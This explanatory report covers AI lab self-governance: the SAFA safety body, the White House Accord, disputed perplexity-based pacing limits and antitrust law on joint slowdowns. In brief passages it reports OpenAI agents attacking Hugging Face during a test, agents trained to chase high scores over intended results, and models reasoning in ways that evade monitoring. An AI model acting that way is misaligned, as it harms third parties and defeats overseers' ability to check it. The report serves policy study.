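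As of early December, none of the three companies had publicly confirmed that SAFA had started work. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis stopped running Google's AI efforts in August, stayed on as Google DeepMind's chair, and planned to spend more time on policy.

### Supporters who mean different things

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Hassabis called the essay "the right path forward" but said the details needed work, according to ETV Bharat.

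Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but said research itself was unlikely to slow. Musk said companies could still keep new capabilities from the public. This would give society more time to prepare for each release, but it would do little about dangers inside a lab. For example, delaying the public release of OpenAI's agents would not have prevented their attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test.

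In the September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also argued that AI companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while governments legislate. This is compatible with the later call for legislation, as long as the voluntary body is not used as an argument against passing a law.

### The case against a common enforcer

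Meta opposes governance of AI by any private or public body and holds that each company should make sure its own products are safe, according to ETV Bharat. The main penalties for carelessness would then be lawsuits and lost customers. One advantage of this approach is that companies cannot use a common rulebook to exclude competitors. Another is that courts can consider the facts of each failure.

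Liability works best when an injured person can prove who caused the harm and the company can pay for it. But a catastrophe might cost more than any company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a risk that could cause $5 trillion of damage. Even if a court held it fully responsible, it could pay at most a tenth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. Amodei therefore wants to keep liability and add regulation.

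Huang's opposition to the White House plan had a similar target, although the available accounts include little of his reasoning beyond doubts about new AI regulation. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips that labs use to train and run their models, and a slowdown could reduce demand for them. This is an inference about Nvidia's incentives, and Huang may hold the same view on principle.

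Developers of open models fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry. They cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and they may have no revenue from those copies to pay for tests. If an assessment cost $2 million, a company with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of that revenue on assessing a single model, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.004%.

Hassabis's exemption for less capable models partly addresses this objection, and the promised board seats would give open-source developers a say. But a small developer would lose the exemption once its model reached the frontier, when it could threaten the founders' business. Testing would also be most justified then, because the model could be more dangerous than anything the developer had made before. Subsidising tests for small developers would address the cost without lowering the standard.

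Other critics think voluntary bodies require too little. In September more than 20 countries and the EU called for replacing corporate self-regulation with binding government oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. In October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to disconnect such models from outside networks at first, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

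Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign that letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. If so, labs would still have reason to share standards for containing their agents, but much less reason to slow down together.

At the Singapore conference where a UN envoy called for common testing standards, the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said countries could not hand cybersecurity over to international institutions. An international enforcement agreement would therefore face resistance from the American government even if the labs supported it.

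### Why Meta signed the White House Accord

About two weeks after Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, Meta signed the White House Accord. The two plans asked for quite different things.

| | Coordinated slowdown | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the pace of development | Yes | No |
| Outside checks | Permanent evaluators with employee-like access | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
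| Who sets the standard | Labs together, with government support | Each company, within shared minimum controls |
| Who asked companies to take part | A competitor | The President |

The simplest explanation is that Meta did not change its mind. Under the Accord, each company is responsible for its own models through its own controls, auditor and board, which is close to what Meta had recommended. A joint slowdown would have let other companies influence when Meta could train or release a model.

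Meta may also have feared the consequences of refusing the President, who can affect a technology company through trade policy, government contracts and investigations. Both explanations are inferences. They also fit Nvidia, which signed the Accord even though Huang had opposed the earlier plan.

A simple competitive calculation explains less. If Meta's models are behind the leaders', as its likely absence from SAFA's first assessments suggests, a slowdown could help it catch up. But Meta would lose that benefit if the limits also applied to it, or if it expected the leaders to use the rules to stay ahead.

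Other companies besides Meta also choose among pledges. In November, ten AI companies and six governments backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, under which companies agree to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, which also reports that the call's enforcement remains unclear.

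| Company | Frontier Model Forum | EU code | White House Accord | Paris call | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | All chapters | Signed | Signed | Founder |
| OpenAI | Founder | All chapters | Signed | Signed | Founder |
| Google | Founder | All chapters | Signed | Not signed | Founder |
| Meta | Member | Refused | Signed | Not signed | Not a founder |
| xAI | Not a member | Safety chapter only | Signed | No report of signing | Not a founder |
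| Mistral | Not a member | All chapters | Not signed | Signed | Not a founder |

Companies' positions on shared standards vary from one initiative to another. Google helped plan SAFA but did not sign the Paris call, while Mistral, which received the lowest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, signed it. Overlapping memberships may make a clean split less likely, because companies that disagree in one forum still meet in another. They also let a company point to a pledge it has signed when critics ask about one it refused.

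### What should a common limit measure?

OpenAI and Anthropic both support pacing, but they disagree about how to measure it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs set common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A lab would pass each limit only once it could monitor and understand its models well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the proposal further on 30 November.

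If a model gave the next three words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

The first limit OpenAI proposed would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, and cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common rules.

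On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, which teaches it to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant.

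OpenAI's models show how much the second stage can change. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used, including scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

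Kaplan also warns that labs could game the measure. A lab near the limit might, for example, stop pretraining early and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning. The limit could then push labs towards riskier training, because badly designed reinforcement learning tasks can teach an agent to pursue a high score instead of the result its developers wanted.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compares open models with the same perplexity over time and estimates that their capabilities grew 52% as fast as those of the best open models. So if the frontier normally rose by 10 points a year, it might still rise by about 5 under a strict cap. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models, and labs under a cap would have a stronger incentive to improve whatever the cap didn't cover.

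OpenAI did not propose using perplexity alone, so these figures are stronger evidence against a limit based only on perplexity than against its full proposal. Kaplan accepts that better pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. This is a good reason to include perplexity, because a measure of pretraining could warn evaluators when monitoring written reasoning was about to become less reliable.

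Perplexity may also be a better way to decide which models need extra rules than the common measure, the amount of computing power used in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point, reasoning that labs keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model, so a threshold based on computing power can miss some of the most capable systems.

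Kaplan would combine measures including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and checks by embedded outside auditors. Labs would also wait before using a new model internally to develop its successor.

This would be harder to game but also harder to enforce. The UN Global Compact's reporting deadline left companies little to dispute, but a lab that failed one of five tests could dispute much more. A body could use a simple number to trigger a closer inspection, then let evaluators decide on penalties.

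The disagreement has not caused a split between the two companies. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and offered to work on shared measures. But no penalty yet depends on which measure is used, and each company may defend its preferred measure more firmly once a limit can delay its own model.

### Refusals, but no expulsions or rival enforcers

Some organizations have clearly refused to sign up, as Meta did with the EU code, and some have left for other reasons, as Access Now did with the Partnership on AI. There is no public evidence that an AI safety body has expelled a developer, that a developer has left one because of a penalty, or that companies opposed to SAFA have founded a rival to enforce different standards.

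The AI Alliance is the closest candidate for a rival to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta and IBM launched it with dozens of other organisations in December 2023 to promote open AI development, five months after four of their competitors founded the Forum. The Alliance's members cared more about openness than the Forum's founders did, but it did not offer competing enforceable safety rules. Meta joined the Forum in May 2024 and continued to support the Alliance.

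AI companies may not have needed a rival body because they can refuse a standard with few consequences. The timber and clothing companies that founded competing bodies faced customers or campaigners who expected them to belong to some standards body. If insurers, governments or large customers began to require membership of a recognised AI safety body, companies that disliked SAFA would have a much stronger reason to create an alternative. The same pressure that made SAFA's penalties effective could therefore also cause a split, unless the insurers, governments and customers refused to recognise a weaker body.

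## What competition law lets a standards body do to its members

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Members of an AI safety body might violate it by expelling a competitor if customers and insurers insisted on membership, because expulsion could shut that competitor out of the market. They might also violate it by agreeing to slow AI development together. Prosecutors can treat the worst violations as crimes, and customers or competitors who lose money can sue for three times their loss.

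### Automatic illegality and case-by-case balancing

Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, almost always harm buyers. Courts treat these as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", and refuse to hear a justification. They judge most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". The person suing must show that the agreement harmed competition, usually with evidence that the group has power over its market. The group can then point to benefits for competition, and the other side can reply that a milder agreement would have achieved them.

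Suppose three labs agree to charge at least $30 a month for a subscription. A court would rule the agreement illegal without asking whether the money paid for safety research. If the same labs agree on a common test of whether a model helps people make weapons, a court would examine how the test affects competition before ruling.

A joint slowdown is harder to classify. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see it as an agreement to limit output, which is usually automatically illegal. The firm says courts would probably view labs more favourably if they funded safety research together but each set its own development schedule.

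### When a body may expel a member

In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private wires to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member, and his business shrank sharply. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court said that such a joint boycott would normally be automatically illegal. Federal law required the exchange to police its members, and that duty could excuse some restraints. It did not excuse this one, because the exchange had not told Silver the charges or let him answer them.

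The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers bought stock through a cooperative, which expelled Pacific Stationery in 1978 without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits, worth about $10,000 that year. The Court decided that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, even without a hearing. For it to be automatically illegal, Pacific would have had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something Pacific needed to compete.

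A standards body can expel members with little legal risk when membership is worth little, but then the threat of expulsion is weak. If a gatekeeper makes membership essential, the threat becomes strong, but courts examine expulsions much more closely. FINRA largely avoids this problem because it has a legal mandate and a government supervisor, which SAFA would lack under its founders' current plan.

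### Safety arguments and packed votes

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its almost 70,000 members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether the danger was real. Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, so a group could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

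That decision is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown, because the main argument for slowing down together is that competition makes labs careless. Even a court that judged the agreement case by case might refuse to count fewer disasters as a benefit. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an American business lobby, one unnamed expert argues that the 1978 decision may rule out weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Other respondents think courts can already tell genuine safety cooperation from a cartel.

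Whether competition law allows a safety rule may depend largely on how the rule affects buyers. A common safety test can help customers compare models, which improves competition, so a court could count that benefit in the rule's favor without weighing safety against competition. A limit on how capable models may become is much harder to defend as good for competition.

A body with a legitimate purpose can still break the law by the way it writes its rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, proposed that the code allow its product in more buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. If all 230 voted as asked, the proposal would have passed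 by 390 to 164 without them.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies' right to lobby the government did not protect what they had done inside a private association. A jury had awarded the plastic maker $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. SAFA's founders could face a similar claim if they filled its committees with their own employees and those employees approved a test that open models could not pass.

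Under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as amended in 2004, if a qualifying standards body notifies the government, courts judge its conduct case by case and it pays only actual damages instead of triple. To qualify, a body must be open to affected parties, balance their interests and offer a fair process with appeals. The protection doesn't extend to member companies, so a lab that voted to expel a rival could still owe triple damages.

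### Four penalties for one failed audit

Suppose an auditor finds that a lab in a safety body released a model without completing the security tests the body requires. The other members consider four penalties.

| Penalty | Main legal danger | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the failed audit | The report is false or slanted towards a competitor | Lowest |
| Withdraw the lab's certificate | Competitors designed the criteria to exclude it, or it cannot sell without the certificate | Fairly low |
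| Expel the lab | Membership gives access to something the lab needs in order to compete | Moderate, but high if membership is essential |
| Jointly refuse to supply computing power | Courts may treat this as an automatically illegal boycott | Highest |

Publishing the audit is the safest option because the members make no agreement about whether to deal with the lab. The lab can keep selling its models, and each customer decides what the findings mean. The report still has to be accurate and independent. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable after a volunteer who worked for a maker of boiler parts helped produce a letter in the society's name that cast doubt on a rival's product. Outside auditors should therefore write the report, and the lab should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication.

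Withdrawing a certificate is a slightly stronger penalty, because the body stops vouching for the lab. This is fairly safe under competition law if the criteria are objective and apply to everyone. It becomes riskier if members also agree not to do business with uncertified labs, because labs then need the certificate to enter the market.

An agreement to cut off computing power would resemble the boycott in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A company's burner had failed the American Gas Association's safety tests, and the company alleged that gas utilities then refused to supply gas for use in it. The Supreme Court held that such a boycott, if proved, would be automatically illegal. The case against such an agreement would be even stronger if cloud providers that also develop AI models agreed to cut off a competing developer. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman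 Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson worries more about companies controlling chips and energy than about competition between models.

A cloud provider that decided by itself to drop the lab after reading the audit would face much less legal risk, although a dominant company must follow further rules. Browser makers enforce their certificate rules in roughly this way, each choosing which issuers to trust. A safety body could publish its findings and leave insurers, cloud providers and large customers to act separately. That might put nearly as much pressure on the lab as a joint refusal, with less legal risk as long as the companies had not privately agreed to act together.

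### Rivals that agreed to limit a clean technology

Competition authorities have rarely dealt with rivals who agreed to restrict technical effort. The closest case to an AI slowdown involves Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Diesel cars can inject a urea solution called AdBlue into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, and a bigger tank allows more cleaning between refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and refill ranges. Each could then be confident that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

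In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had based a cartel decision only on limits to technical development, and partly for that reason it cut the fines by 20%. It did not object to some of what the engineers had discussed, such as a standard opening for filling the tank.

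The carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI labs would be holding back one they consider dangerous. This difference could matter because European law allows some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers, but the labs would have to prove that the restriction was necessary. An American exemption would not protect them in Europe.

An AI safety body would come closest to the carmakers' conduct if it limited how much safety work its members did. For example, members that resented a more careful rival might agree not to delay any release by more than 30 days for testing. A minimum testing period would be easier to defend, because any lab could still compete by being safer.

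### From coordinated pausing to a lawsuit

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing". When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they had studied the danger and put safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to hold developers to this: public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement. They thought the scheme promising but warned that developers would have to avoid breaking antitrust law.

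Three years later, the agreement between labs looks the most vulnerable of the four options to a competition-law challenge, and a legal requirement the least, because companies can obey a law without agreeing with one another. Amodei's proposal in September 2026 went beyond a pause after a failed test and asked labs to coordinate the general pace of development. A short pause in response to a specific danger would be easier to justify than an open-ended slowdown.

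On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company previously called xAI. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would if they were competing, which makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day it appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several labs acknowledged that labs are under pressure not to slow down alone.

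The plaintiffs argue in their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that the law does not permit "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is essentially the rule from the engineers' case. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

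A slowdown could be expensive for the companies if the plaintiffs won. Suppose the slowdown made 10 million subscriptions, each costing $20 a month, worth 5% less for six months. The loss would be $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million.

### Would public support count as an agreement?

To decide whether companies have made an agreement, courts look for what the Supreme Court has called "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Companies that behave alike have not necessarily agreed to anything. The four companies' public statements set no speed limit, date or penalty, and Musk doubted that research would slow. But competitors can form an agreement without a written contract, for instance by knowingly accepting an invitation to join a plan. An invitation can be unlawful even if it is made in public. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, an advertising company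 whose chief executive had used a call with financial analysts to invite a rival to end a price war.

The plaintiffs may look for better evidence in the companies' private conversations. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Those talks would help the plaintiffs little if they covered only threats and tests, but notes about when each company planned to train its next model would help them far more.

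Recent rulings on hotel prices show how uncertain this area is. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two lawsuits accusing casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared pricing software. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case in 2025, but a different appeals court revived the Atlantic City case in July 2026, partly because the hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were also supplying private data. The AI suit is in California, where the Las Vegas ruling is binding. Even so, a shared AI auditor could raise the same problem if it passed one lab's plans to another, so it would need to keep each lab's plans separate.

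The subscribers also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. The Legal 500 reports that a federal judge recently dismissed a claim that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would have been available without the deals. AI subscribers would face a similar difficulty. OpenAI, for example, paused some training after the Hugging Face incident in July, and could therefore attribute a later delay to its own safety problems rather than to the agreement.

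So far the reported defence has been procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

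Meta and Microsoft did not publicly accept the proposal, and the plaintiffs did not sue them. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, points out that Zuckerberg's reasons for declining closely match the plaintiffs' argument. The suit therefore gives other companies a reason to stay out of a joint slowdown even if they think it would make AI safer.

### The request for a waiver

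In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though officials would not have to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

Altman and Amodei may both be right, because the legal risk depends on what the labs discuss. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by properly sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that the same reasoning could cover flaws in AI models, incident reports and defensive techniques, but not necessarily release dates or the pace of development. Altman's position is therefore stronger when labs share warnings, and Amodei's is stronger when they agree on limits.

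FTC chair Ferguson said on 15 September, as a personal opinion, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for regulation, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, thought existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products.

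The Justice Department was more open to offering guidance. Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust work, said the department was considering an update to the 2014 statement and would meet any lab that asked, but that no lab had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) calls the exemption broad, and it sounds like more than the narrow waiver Amodei had described.

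Most experts in the Chamber of Commerce's survey also opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. For example, a company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter would not stop subscribers from suing, though a court might find it persuasive. An exemption from Congress could block private suits, but a broad one could also remove a small lab's main protection against unfair expulsion.

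### Treating a broken promise as deception

A regulator can also enforce a voluntary standard without anyone expelling a member. The FTC can act against deceptive statements, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company tells customers that outsiders test every model before release but skips some of the tests, the agency could bring a case based on that claim, without any agreement among the company's competitors.

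The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary codes. In 2011 it accused Google of breaking its privacy promises when it launched a social network called Buzz. It also said Google had misrepresented its compliance with Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for companies that transferred personal data from Europe. Google settled without a fine but accepted 20 years of outside privacy audits. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to resolve charges that it had broken that settlement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC's complaint also accused Google of misstating its compliance with the online advertising industry's own code.

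Ferguson's approach allows similar cases about AI. In August the FTC chair said the agency's AI enforcement focused on companies that exaggerated what their products could do in their marketing. A false claim about safety testing could fit that description, although a breach of an obscure internal policy might not matter enough to customers to support a case.

A company's statement that it has hired an outside auditor is either true or false, but it is much harder to prove that a company deceived anyone by saying it "will aim to" hold a board meeting, the wording the White House Accord's signatories used. A company can also usually withdraw a promise openly if it meant the promise when it made it. Deception law therefore penalises dishonesty more than carelessness and, like California's SB 53, gives labs a reason to promise less.

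A safety body could limit this problem by requiring each member to publish a yearly statement that names its auditor and lists the tests it has completed. A refusal would be easy to spot, and the FTC could take action against a lab that lied. A lab could leave the body to avoid making the next statement, but leaving would not excuse a false statement it had already made.

The Justice Department may also give the Accord some force. On 3 December it issued a memo on corporate use of AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo creates no new legal regime. But the memo cites the Accord and says that companies should have rigorous internal controls and fix problems quickly. A signatory that never set up the promised controls might therefore find it harder to persuade prosecutors investigating another matter that it had acted responsibly.
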